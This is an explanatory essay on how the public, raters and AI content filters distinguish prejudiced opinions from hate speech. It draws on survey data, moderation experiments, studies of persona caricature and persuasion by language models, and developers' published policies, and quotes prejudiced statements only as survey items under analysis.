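The most direct evidence comes from the *2017 Free Speech and Tolerance Survey* by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,300 American adults online for Cato in August 2017. Respondents read 12 descriptions, such as "A person who says that homosexuality is a sin", and labeled each one "hateful", "offensive, but not hateful" or "not offensive or hateful".

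A majority of Americans chose "hateful" for only three survey items: using a slur against a member of a racial minority (61%), saying that one race is genetically superior to another (57%) and calling gay people vulgar names (56%). Fewer (43%) chose it for calling a woman a vulgar name. The people who labeled tweets for Davidson and colleagues also tended to treat sexism as only offensive. Americans were divided over calling homosexuality a sin, which 42% considered offensive but not hateful, while 28% each chose "hateful" and neither. Saying that women should not fight in combat was hateful to 15%, only offensive to 52% and neither to 31%.

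The Cato Institute reported these gaps between liberals and conservatives, using "hateful" for some statements and "hateful or offensive" for others:

| Statement | Label | All | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A racial slur | Hateful | 61% | 81% | 43% |
| Transgender people have a mental disorder | Hateful | 35% | 59% | 17% |
| All white people are racist | Hateful | 40% | 35% | 44% |
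| America is an evil country | Hateful | 34% | 29% | 39% |
| The police are racist | Hateful | 27% | 17% | 39% |
| Homosexuality is a sin | Hateful or offensive | 70% | 90% | 47% |
| Women should not fight in combat | Hateful or offensive | 67% | 87% | 47% |
| Illegal immigrants should be deported | Hateful or offensive | 60% | 80% | 36% |
| Islam is taking over Europe | Hateful or offensive | 55% | 79% | 33% |

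Most conservatives agreed that slurs are at least offensive but were less willing to call them hateful, so the disagreement about slurs is mostly about which word to use. On the last four statements, the two sides disagree about whether the speaker has done anything wrong.

Conservatives were more likely than liberals to see statements attacking the police, America and white people as hateful. The first two fall outside nearly every legal or platform definition of hate speech, because policing is an occupation and America is a state. Both sides seem to use "hateful" partly to mean hostility to whatever they value.

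When people call an opinion offensive, they may sometimes mean little more than that they think it is wrong. In a Fox News poll that the Cato Institute cites, 26% of Americans did not think women should fight in combat. In Cato's own survey, 67% found that view at least offensive. The two polls asked different people, but together they suggest that few people disagree with the view without being offended by it.

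Answers also differ by religion, age and race. Only 7% of evangelical Protestants thought it hateful to call homosexuality a sin, compared with 38% of people with no religion. Among people aged 18 to 24, 41% thought it hateful, compared with 17% of those aged 55 to 64. Black Americans were slightly less likely than white Americans to think so (21% against 27%), but more likely to think it hateful to deport illegal immigrants.

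Cato's headline result is weaker evidence. It found that 82% think it would be hard to ban hate speech because people can't agree on what is hateful. That statement combines a conclusion with a reason, so someone who thinks a ban would be hard because of the Constitution would probably agree with it too.

### Tolerating insults to minorities

Newer and wider surveys ask whether people should be free to say things that offend minorities. In a 2021 survey of 33 countries, The Future of Free Speech's *Who Cares about Free Speech* (2022) found median support of 43% for allowing such statements, compared with 61% for statements that offend the respondent's own religion and 90% for criticism of the government. In 24 of the 38 countries where Pew Research Center asked a similar question in 2015, fewer than half of people would have allowed statements offensive to minorities, though 67% of Americans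 would have.

Americans have since become more divided by age. According to a Conversation article reprinted in the Macau Daily Times, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 34 would allow speech that offends minorities, compared with 70% of those over 55. The researchers reported in Reason that support among the younger group had fallen 12 points since 2021. The Future of Free Speech (2025), though, found that tolerance for sensitive statements changed little in most countries between 2021 and October 2024.

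That survey's sensitive statements include some that support gay relationships. Between 2021 and 2024, people in India, Lebanon, South Africa, Mexico and the United States became more willing to let the government prevent people from making such statements. So raters in some countries might want to exclude friendly opinions about gay people as well as hostile ones, or instead of them.

These results show what people would permit, not what they find hateful. In Cato's survey, 79% of Americans thought it morally unacceptable to say things that might offend racial or religious groups, but only 40% wanted the government to prevent hate speech in public.

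### Severity matters more than the target

A respondent who hears "offensive to minorities" may picture a tasteless joke or a death threat. Experiments avoid this ambiguity by showing people specific posts and randomly varying their features, so differences in the ratings can be attributed to those features.

In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025), 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans acted as moderators and each judged eight invented social media posts attacking women, Muslim immigrants or a political camp. Each post insulted, vilified, threatened or discriminated against the group, in a milder or a harsher version. The milder discriminatory post about Muslims called for keeping them out of the country, and the harsher one called for deporting them. For every group, the harsher threat was that its members should be killed.

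| Comparison | Difference in hatefulness, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Harsher threat instead of milder discrimination | 42 |
| Muslim immigrants as the target instead of conservatives | 7 |
| Left-wing rater instead of right-wing rater | 6 |
| Women as the target instead of conservatives | 4 |
| Female rater instead of male rater | 3 |

The content of the post mattered far more than anything else. The comparison overstates its effect a little, because it sets a call for killing against the mildest kind of post, but no plausible adjustment would reduce 42 to 7. Support for action by the platform, such as deleting the post, rose by 55 percentage points between the same two kinds of post. The personal identities of the sender and the person attacked made no detectable difference.

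People can agree that a feature makes a statement more hateful and still disagree widely about how hateful the statement is. "Women should be punched in the face" was among the six most hateful statements in both countries, but only about 60% of participants found it very or extremely hateful, and at most 52% wanted it deleted. Participants wanted no sanction for most of the discriminatory posts, both milder and harsher. This is relevant to the two test answers about jobs, which also call for unequal treatment without insulting or threatening anyone.

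Germans and Americans gave the posts similar hatefulness ratings, but Americans were less willing to punish. They wanted the platform to do nothing about 47% of the posts, compared with 37% for Germans.

Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that demanded punishment for "those filthy animals". They kept the wording the same but randomly varied whether the post attacked someone for their ethnicity or skin color, their gender or their sexual orientation. Overall, 72% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, and 7% would have left it alone.

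Support for removal or suspension was 74% when the post attacked someone's ethnicity, 72% for sexual orientation and 69% for gender. Support varied much more between countries, from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. The target also affected Americans' answers more than most others'. About 48% of Americans wanted removal or suspension when the post attacked someone's gender, compared with 60% for ethnicity.

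In most of the ten countries, people on the far right were less likely than people on the far left to want removal or suspension. The gap was 14 points in France and 24 in Britain, but there was no clear gap in Slovakia or South Africa. How people weighed free speech against protection from harm predicted their answers better than politics did, and it mattered in every country.

Results from other experiments differ on how much the target matters. *Toxic speech and limited demand for content moderation on social media*, which reports two experiments with 5,130 and 3,734 participants, found that both severity and target made a difference. Theocharis and colleagues report that threats against LGBTQ people prompted more demand for action than similar threats against other groups. They also describe work by Solomon and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on which groups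 most need protection, especially Black and Jewish people, but not on how much speech to restrict.

### The same posts, different raters

People who build hate speech datasets often treat disagreement between raters as noise and keep the majority label. This makes sense if the disagreement comes from random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Maarten Sap and colleagues tested whether raters' beliefs explain some of the disagreement.

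In two online studies, people of varied backgrounds and politics rated how toxic posts were. Some posts were hostile to Black people, some were vulgar and some used African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The researchers also measured the raters' politics, views on free speech and how strongly they held racist beliefs. Conservatives and people with high scores for racist beliefs were less likely than other raters to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

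These are correlations, but they matter for anyone recruiting a panel. The raters who were most lenient about hostility to Black people were the ones who shared it. Hiring a thousand more raters with the same beliefs as the existing panel would make the label more stable but no fairer.

Judgments of what is hateful also differ between cultures. For *Multi3Hate* (2024), raters in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labeled the same set of memes. The Chinese raters classified about 63% of them as hate speech and the Americans about 51%.

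The researchers also measured agreement within each country, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement between raters from the same country was 0.47 in the United States, 0.45 in Germany, 0.43 in China, 0.40 in India and 0.39 in Mexico, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If about half of all labels are "hate speech", two raters choosing at random would disagree half the time, and these scores mean that two people from the same country disagreed on roughly 27% to 31% of the memes.

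*Multi3Hate* describes this as a consensus within each culture. The scores are at least as high as those in earlier hate speech research, but that is a low standard. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones.

Any two groups of raters will disagree somewhat, so *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared agreement between countries with agreement between randomly picked groups of raters. Raters from closely related countries agreed more than the random groups did, and raters from culturally distant countries agreed significantly less. Labels from Singapore tended to differ most from the rest. All the posts were in English, so translation can't explain the differences.

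### Why the line moves

Even a panel that agrees today may judge differently in ten years. In 2016, Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of psychologists' concepts of harm. He traced it in abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. A concept can widen to include milder cases or new kinds of cases. Glick and Fiske's idea of benevolent sexism, for example, extended the concept of prejudice to a new kind of case.

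Haslam describes the widening. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) proposed a cause: people widen a category when its clear cases become rare. They showed participants 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, they showed some participants fewer blue ones, and those participants began to call purplish dots blue.

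Participants counted more dots as blue as blue dots became rarer, even when the researchers warned them of the change, told them to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common instead, participants became stricter about what counted as blue. They also widened their definitions in more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rare, participants saw neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected ambiguous ones.

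If hate speech works the same way, a rater who hardly ever sees a slur will start to find milder remarks hateful. In the experiment by Munzert and colleagues, participants rated the first post they saw as more hateful than later ones, perhaps because they had seen worse by the time they rated the later posts. But they also became more willing to delete posts, which comparison with worse posts alone doesn't explain.

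Judgments of dots on a screen are weak evidence about a society's moral vocabulary, and the effect may not even hold for other visual tasks. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most studies of visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag, people are less likely to report an ambiguous item when targets are rare.

Categories can also widen because people have learned something. English courts did not treat rape within marriage as a crime until 1991. The concept of rape grew to include it because people came to accept that a wife could refuse and that forcing her did the same kind of harm. This explanation doesn't require other rapes to have become rare. The participants in Levari and colleagues' study, by contrast, learned nothing new about purple dots. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether wider concepts are good or bad.

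One way to tell the two apart is to ask what reason people could give for the change. USC Dornsife's *Americans’ tolerance for hate speech and racist rhetoric is declining* describes research by the political scientists Chong and Levy, who found that American liberals had become less tolerant of racist speech while conservatives had become slightly more tolerant of it. Chong and Levy attribute this partly to arguments about equality and the harm of prejudice, which persuaded more liberals than conservatives. Those arguments are a reason for the change, but people can be persuaded that speech does harm without having evidence that it does.

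Both explanations probably apply to attitudes towards gay people. Britons have had far more chance to know openly gay neighbors since 1990, and they meet fewer people who would object to having them. A developer can't undo either change but can keep the proportion of clear cases the same in every batch that raters see. Participants in Levari and colleagues' experiments did not shift their judgments when the proportion stayed constant.

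### What happens if raters vote

Suppose a developer recruits liberals and conservatives who answer as Cato's respondents did, and excludes a statement if more than half of the panel objects to it. If s is the liberal share of the panel, and L and C are the shares of liberals and conservatives who object, the panel excludes the statement when

sL + (1 − s)C > 0.5

If "hateful or offensive" counts as an objection, 80% of liberals (L) and 36% of conservatives (C) object to the view that illegal immigrants should be deported. The panel excludes the statement if more than about 32% of its members are liberal. A panel that is 40% liberal would therefore exclude it and one that is 25% liberal would keep it, even though each group's views are the same in both panels. If only "hateful" counts, a panel would have to be more than 78% liberal to exclude the claim that transgender people have a mental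 disorder.

The choice of label has an even larger effect. A rule that excludes statements a national majority calls hateful would remove three of Cato's 12 items. If the majority only had to call them offensive, the rule would remove all 12, including the statement that the police are racist.

Requiring a majority in both camps works badly, though it sounds fairer. No item was hateful to most conservatives, so excluding only "hateful" opinions would exclude nothing, not even racial slurs. Excluding opinions rated at least "offensive" would remove slurs, but also the statement about the police, which 73% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans found at least offensive. That statement criticizes an institution, and a model that had to avoid every opinion like it would be of little use for discussing politics.

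The verdict of a small panel also depends on who happens to be picked for it. If 28% of people think it hateful to call homosexuality a sin, a majority of a randomly chosen panel of three will call it hateful about 19% of the time. If 60% of people object to a statement, a majority vote will still keep it 35% of the time with a panel of three, compared with about 2% with a panel of 101.

A larger panel can't correct a prejudice that most of its members share. In a country like Egypt, where most people don't want gay neighbors, most raters would hold the attitude they are judging, and Sap and colleagues' results suggest that they would judge it leniently. A majority can also outvote the people most affected. In Cato's survey, 43% of Latinos but only 18% of white Americans called it hateful to say that illegal immigrants should be deported.

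Raters are more useful when they answer narrower questions, such as whether a statement calls for violence, compares people to animals or ranks one group below another. Raters for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus answered similar questions. Raters' beliefs would still influence their answers somewhat, since right-wing participants in Munzert and colleagues' experiment gave lower hatefulness ratings even to plain insults and threats. The developer would have to decide openly which of these features justify exclusion, and could not present that decision as the result of a vote.

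## Does a survey answer become hate speech when a language model gives it?

A survey answer usually doesn't become hate speech when a language model gives it, because the wording stays as mild as it was on the questionnaire. But a prejudice that someone confided to an interviewer now reaches a product's customers, and when the model states it in its own voice, they may take it for the view of the model or the company behind it.

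### What the respondent does and what the model does

Most definitions of hate speech assume a speaker who chooses to address other people and picks the words, but in a survey the interviewer raises the subject, supplies the wording and promises confidentiality. The respondent isn't talking to gay people or about any particular gay person. Someone who kept quiet out of politeness would make the survey less accurate. The public sees only a percentage, and hardly anyone would accuse the World Values Survey of hate speech for publishing it.

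Unlike a survey respondent, who has an attitude but barely makes an utterance, a language model makes utterances constantly and may have no attitudes at all. If a model trained on Russian survey results answers that it would not want gay neighbors, it does so because training raised the probability of those words, which doesn't require the model to dislike gay people.

A statement can be hate speech without any hatred behind it, as Alexander Brown argued, so a language model's lack of hatred wouldn't settle whether its answer is hate speech. A printer who produces racist leaflets for money may feel no hatred for the people they target, but the leaflets are just as hateful.

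Tests that depend on the speaker are harder to apply to a language model. Two of the Rabat factors, for example, are the speaker's intent and standing, and a model has no clear intent to examine. A critic would have to look instead at the developer who chose the target distribution, or at the customer who deployed the model publicly.

A speaker's authority can also change what the same words do, as the philosopher Rae Langton argued in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993). In her example, a legislator in Pretoria says, while enacting apartheid laws, that Black people may not vote. Those words help take the vote away, whereas a newspaper report of them would not. Most chatbots have no such authority, but a model that screens job applications has some. If it matched the worldwide survey figure by acting on the view that men have more right to scarce jobs in 46% of its decisions, it would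 be applying a survey answer as a hiring policy.

### Three uses of one answer

In the World Values Survey, 66% of Russians said they did not want homosexuals as neighbors. A developer whose target distribution includes that figure can use it in three ways.

| Use | What the model might produce | Audience | Endorsement | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the share | "In the survey, 66% of Russians did not want gay neighbors" | The user | None | Nobody |
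| Answering as a kind of person | "I'm a pensioner in Omsk and I wouldn't want them next door" | The user, a researcher or the public | The character's | Gay people, and Russians too if the portrait is unfair |
| Answering in its own voice | "I would not want gay neighbors", in about 66 conversations out of 100 | The user, who may be gay | Apparently the model's | Gay people |

A model that reports the share is doing what a newspaper does, and the main risk is getting it wrong. If Pakistan's surprisingly low figure comes from reversed codes, for example, a model that repeats it gives gay Pakistanis false reassurance. Loose wording is also a risk, since "Russians don't want gay neighbors" leaves out the third of Russians who did not object. An exclusion rule can't help with either problem, and if it stopped the model from reporting the figure, it would only make the model less informative.

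When a model answers as a persona, whether the answer becomes hate speech depends almost entirely on who reads it and what they know about it. A researcher who tests a questionnaire on a thousand simulated respondents may look only at the totals, so each answer has about as much of an audience as the original interview did. A novelist who asks for a bigoted landlord is asking for a fictional character. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own views. An answer given as the pensioner in Omsk is performative as long as the user knows that the pensioner is invented.

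If someone posts the pensioner's remarks on a forum as the words of a real Russian, readers no longer know that a model wrote them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to create fake personas that mislead people about how widely a view is held. This rule applies equally to fake personas of Russians who like their gay neighbors, since the deception is wrong whatever opinion they express.

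When the model answers in its own voice, no character or percentage puts the answer in context. Each user sees one opinion, and only someone who can compare thousands of conversations sees the diversity that distributional alignment is supposed to preserve. Suppose a model matches the American figure of 13%. If a million people ask it about gay neighbors, about 130,000 get the hostile answer, and a person who asks in ten separate conversations has a 75% chance of getting it at least once. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this kind of randomness is undesirable when a developer needs tight control over a model's behavior, and an assistant that talks to the public seems like a clear case.

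"I would not want gay neighbors" is normally still an offensive opinion rather than hate speech when a language model gives it as an answer. It contains no insult, threat or call to action, and it answers a question the user asked. It comes closer to hate speech if the model adds any of those elements or makes the remark unprompted. A housing assistant that volunteered it to a gay couple looking for an apartment would be telling particular people that they were unwelcome, and in many countries the company could face a discrimination claim.

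### When the persona is a caricature

A model can also be badly wrong about the people it imitates. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Its most likely answer was "depends on the situation", and it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, that probability rose to 73.9%.

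In the survey, about 31% of Russians chose that answer, roughly the same share as Americans. The most common Russian answer, at 42.1%, was that such sex is acceptable, but the model gave it a probability of 0.5%. The model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. The model therefore replaced the most common view in Russia with a stereotype, which goes further than exaggerating a real tendency.

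That model is long out of date, but researchers have found similar problems in newer ones. In *CoMPosT* (2023), Myra Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Diyi Yang proposed a test for caricature. They checked whether a simulated person's text differed from what the model writes by default, and whether it was more about the person's identity than about the topic. They found that GPT-4's imitations of political and marginalized groups were especially prone to caricature.

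Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 people in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025). They asked people to speak for their own group and to imagine what members of other groups would say. For some groups, the models' answers resembled the outsiders' guesses more than the members' own answers. The models' answers were also less varied than the members'.

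Models have particular trouble representing people who don't fit the stereotype. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024), Andy Liu, Mona Diab and Daniel Fried found that models were 9.7% less steerable towards unusual combinations of traits, such as a liberal who wants more military spending, than towards expected ones. A devout Nigerian who doesn't object to living next to a gay couple is another such combination, and the survey found that 11% of Nigerians did not object.

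The errors can ruin research even when the averages look right. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT imitate real American respondents and rate how warmly they felt towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the answers varied less. Of the statistical relationships between respondents' traits and their feelings, 48% differed significantly from those in the real survey, and about a third of those ran in the opposite direction.

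Training on the shares of real respondents who gave each answer should reduce caricature, because the developer no longer relies on what the model associates with the word "Russian". But it doesn't eliminate caricature, since the model that Ma and colleagues fitted to the public's pooled answers became worse at reproducing differences between groups.

### The case for keeping prejudiced answers

Researchers have the strongest reason to keep these answers, and forecasting is not their only use for them. A charity, for example, might want to test a campaign against wife-beating on simulated respondents before paying for a real trial. If the developer has removed everyone who thinks a beating can be justified, the campaign will appear to have no effect, because none of the remaining respondents need persuading.

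The other reason is fairness to the people who hold these views. Sorensen and colleagues argue that if a model is so heavily aligned with one outlook that nobody can steer it to another, it is of little use to people who don't share that outlook. Durmus and colleagues worry that models could spread a dominant worldview and make people's perspectives more alike. If an American company deletes the answers of the 89% of Nigerians who did not want gay neighbors and calls the result a model of Nigerian opinion, Nigerians can fairly object that the model reflects the opinions the company wishes they had.

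The fairness argument is a good reason for a model to describe these people accurately and to state their reasons well when asked, but a much weaker reason for an assistant to adopt their views at random when it talks to strangers. A conservative Nigerian gains very little if the assistant tells somebody else that it wouldn't want gay neighbors. Gay Nigerians also use assistants, and they would suffer most of the harm.

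Personas complicate this, because a developer has to decide which ones to allow. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to rule out steering a model towards hate speech, but admit that any list of exclusions risks being subjective or arbitrary. Someone who asks for a typical Egyptian view of women and work is asking for a prejudiced answer, whether or not they know it.

### Does prejudice from a model do harm?

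People who would remove prejudiced answers worry that these answers may hurt users in the targeted group and make the prejudice seem normal to everyone else.

Most of the evidence on whether such speech hurts people comes from studies of human speakers. David Frost and Adam Fingerhut followed 62 same-sex couples in four American states that voted on same-sex marriage in 2012 (*Daily exposure to negative campaign messages decreases same-sex couples' psychological and relational well-being*, 2016). On days when people noticed more messages against same-sex marriage, they reported worse moods and less satisfaction with their relationships. The study is relevant here because campaign messages resemble survey answers more than slurs do. But the researchers did not control who saw which messages, and people in a bad mood may notice more hostility.

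The experiments on whether a model can change users' minds are better. The most relevant is *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), which used a model that gave inconsistent answers, as a model sampling from a distribution would. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl noticed that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. They showed 767 Americans one answer or the other, then asked for their own judgment. People tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. When the only way to save the five was to push a stranger off a bridge, the advice changed which side the majority took. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgment without it.

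Writing assistants have a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant suggested favorable text were about twice as likely to argue that it is good as those without an assistant, and their answers to a later survey shifted too. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this finding to political topics with 2,582 participants. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about the bias did not remove its influence.

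Language models can sway even partisans. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss policies with a model that leaned left, leaned right or had no deliberate lean. Participants moved towards the model's position even when it went against their own party. However, the researchers chose political topics that few people knew much about, and someone's feelings about gay neighbors are probably harder to change than their opinion of an obscure conservation law.

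All these models gave people reasons, or at least sentences to use as their own, and a bare survey answer gives them neither. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. The most persuasive models were the ones that made the most factual claims. A model that only picks "agree" for "men make better political leaders" should therefore persuade fewer people than any of these experiments suggests, at least until the user asks it to explain its answer.

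Repeated exposure to hate speech might dull people's reactions even if it doesn't persuade them. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (2018), by Wiktor Soral, Michał Bilewicz and Mikołaj Winiewski, combined two large Polish surveys with an experiment. In the surveys, people who met hate speech more often were less bothered by it and more prejudiced. In the experiment, participants who had read a series of hateful comments became less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced towards its targets than a control group. However, the experiment had only 76 participants, and the comments were far nastier than anything in the World Values Survey.

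Learning about other people's prejudice may matter more than how nasty the words are. Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin ran an experiment in heavily Republican states just before the 2016 presidential election (*From Extreme to Mainstream*, 2020). They asked people to authorize a donation to an anti-immigrant organization. When participants expected their decision to stay private, 54% agreed, compared with 34% when they thought others might find out. In another group, who were told that Donald Trump was certain to win in their state, this gap nearly disappeared.

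The news made people less embarrassed about the hostility they already felt toward immigrants, but no more hostile in private. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck found a similar pattern in the opposite direction in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017). After the US Supreme Court ruled for same-sex marriage, Americans thought more of their fellow citizens supported it, but their own opinions did not change.

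Learning what others think can also change private beliefs. In *Changing Racial Beliefs by Providing Consensus Information* (2001), Charles Stangor, Gretchen Sechrist and John Jost told white students that other people thought better or worse of Black people than the students had assumed. The students' own beliefs shifted in the same direction, and the change was still present a week later. Information about members of their own group had the most influence.

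These experiments complicate the argument that answers should be removed because they make prejudice seem normal. They tested the effect of telling people what others think, which is what a model does when it reports the share of people who hold a view. Reporting is the use that least resembles hate speech, yet it has the most direct evidence of a normalizing effect. Nobody has shown that people treat a chatbot's own opinion as evidence of what their neighbors think, although a chatbot that claims to speak for the average citizen might well have that effect.

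Accurate figures can also reduce prejudice when people overestimate how common it is. Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested this in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) with young married men in Saudi Arabia, who underestimated how many of the other participants supported women working outside the home. Among the men told the true figure, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. A British user who thinks everyone secretly objects to gay neighbors would likewise learn that the true figure is 4%. A user in Russia might find their country's figure discouraging or a relief, depending on what they had expected. Suppressing such figures would have unpredictable effects on prejudice and leave people misinformed.

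The case for own-voice sampling is weaker. It gives users no reliable information about the population, and the experiments on advice and writing suggest that it could influence some users without their noticing. One short answer probably has little effect, but it also has almost no benefit for the user.

### What AI developers' rules allow

OpenAI's published rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), include a case very close to the neighbor answer. In it, a user asks for an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn that ends "No white people". The model should write the advertisement but leave out the racial exclusion because it is discriminatory. If the user asks for "No parents" instead, the model should include it. By the same reasoning, a model should not write "No gays", since sexual orientation is on OpenAI's list of protected characteristics.

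The advertisement would help someone exclude real people, while the survey answer only expresses a wish to exclude them. OpenAI's rule for mere expression is that a model must not produce hateful content about protected groups, including slurs, insults and any language that "demeans or dehumanizes". The model may quote or describe such content for critical, analytical or educational purposes, as long as it does not endorse the content, so it may report that 66% of Russians object to gay neighbors. Neither developers nor users can override the ban on hateful content.

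A separate default covers contested opinion. On moral questions, the model should give relevant context, including different cultural views, without taking a stance. The exception is a fundamental violation of human rights, such as slavery or genocide, which the model should clearly call wrong. Wife-beating would probably qualify, so the exception would stop a model from condoning it in its own voice because of the content of that answer. The default against taking sides would usually stop the model from saying "employers should prefer nationals" or the opposite. A model that followed these rules would hardly ever need a rule excluding particular answers when speaking in its own voice, because it would not be sampling opinions.

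OpenAI gives one example of a model choosing at random. When a user insists that the model pick a side, it may say that it is flipping an imaginary coin and then give the result. A model matched to a survey also chooses its answer at random, with probabilities set by the population's answers, but it normally doesn't tell the user. Telling the user would remove most of the impression that the model endorses the answer.

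Developers and users can override the default against taking sides, but not the ban on hateful content. A developer may instruct the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. To that user, the persona's opinion looks like the model's own. Users can also ask for one-sided arguments, such as a case for Stalin as a good leader, but the model should refuse to give reasons for putting Christians in camps. It is unclear whether a developer could request a persona who thinks that men make better political leaders. That depends on whether ranking women lower "demeans" them, which OpenAI leaves to interpretation.

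These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rules on hate in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, but both updates included small edits that the notes do not describe.

Anthropic's emphasis on honesty leads to a similar result. Its constitution asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. A model that picks an opinion at random and presents it as its own breaks that rule, whether the opinion is tolerant or hostile. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because one model that talks to so many people could make their opinions more alike. And it holds unrequested statements to a higher standard than those a user or customer asked for, which favors personas over spontaneous opinions.

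Anthropic's rules for customers are stricter about discrimination than about opinion. They forbid customers to promote "discriminatory practices" based on protected attributes, which include gender, sexual orientation and national origin. A campaign that used Claude to argue that employers should favor men over women would probably break this rule. It is harder to say whether a campaign to favor citizens over immigrants would, because citizenship and national origin overlap but are not the same. A political scientist who simulates voters with either opinion is not promoting it.

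MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades outputs instead. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a model prompts in 12 hazard categories, including hate. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, other models then judge whether each response violates the guidelines. A summary by the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, describes hateful responses as ones that are demeaning or derogatory, cause emotional harm, or force exclusion and isolation. The summary also covers responses that demean or dehumanize people for sensitive personal characteristics, but it lists them under "Privacy", almost certainly by mistake. These characteristics don't include profession, political affiliation or criminal history, so criticism of the police would not count as hate.

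"Causes emotional harm" is a much wider test than the others because it depends on how the hearer feels. Read literally, it would cover four of the five test answers whenever they upset a woman or a gay user, and the fifth whenever it upset an immigrant. It could even cover an accurate report of how many Nigerians reject gay neighbors, since that might hurt a gay Nigerian more than an insult from a chatbot would.

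## Can filters and safety-trained models apply the distinction?

Filters and safety-trained models can apply the distinction only partly. Automatic filters are much better at catching abuse than polite statements of inequality, and a better definition corrects only a minority of their mistakes. Safety-trained models tend to avoid most of the prejudiced answers, though to varying degrees, and they do so even when they are supposed to reflect a population that often gives those answers.

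A developer doesn't need a filter to choose which survey answers to exclude. GlobalOpinionQA has about four answers to each question, or some 10,000 in total, and one person spending ten seconds on each could check them all in 28 hours. But a model trained on those answers will explain them in its own words, in far more conversations than people can read, so the developer has to rely on software to tell prejudiced opinions from hate speech in what the model writes.

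### Survey statements as a test for filters

The most direct test used statements very similar to the test answers. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, collected 764 statements from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism and related attitudes, including Glick and Fiske's inventory. Of these, 536 are sexist and 228 are egalitarian statements that the questionnaires score in reverse. The researchers used some of the sexist statements to draw up a coding scheme that treats a message's content and its phrasing separately. It has four types of sexist content:

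| Type of content | What it covers | Closest test answer |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral expectations | Rules for how women and men ought to behave | None |
| Stereotypes and comparisons | Claims about how the sexes differ | Men make better political leaders |
| Endorsement of inequality | Accepting that the sexes are unequal and defending it | Men have more right to scarce jobs |
| Denial of inequality and rejection of feminism | Claims that women already have equality, or opposition to feminism | None |

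Phrasing can be uncivil and sexist (insulting someone for being a woman), uncivil but not sexist (swearing at someone for other reasons) or civil. A message counts as sexist if its content or its phrasing is sexist, so a polite message with sexist content counts.

This scheme fits the distinction between prejudice and hate speech fairly well. A prejudiced attitude shows in the content, while much of what people call hate speech is also phrased abusively. Survey answers are always phrased civilly. A filter that lets civilly phrased sexism through is therefore wrong if the developer wants to exclude prejudice, but may be correct if the developer wants to exclude only hate speech.

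People usually recognized the sexist statements. Five American crowdworkers rated each one, and the majority agreed with the questionnaires' classification for 743 of the 764. Most of the exceptions were flattering statements about women or sexist statements about men. The workers had first passed a test on the researchers' definition, so the result shows that people can apply a definition they have learned, but not that the public shares it.

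Software did much worse. Researchers usually score filters by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that deserve a flag) with recall (the share of deserving messages that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, sexist and not sexist. When the classes are equally large, as they were in this test, tossing a coin scores about 50%. The best filter trained on the questionnaire statements scored 72%, and the best one trained mostly on tweets scored 63%. The second filter misclassified about 37 statements in 100, if its errors were spread evenly between the classes. On ordinary tweets from a familiar source, filters scored over 90%.

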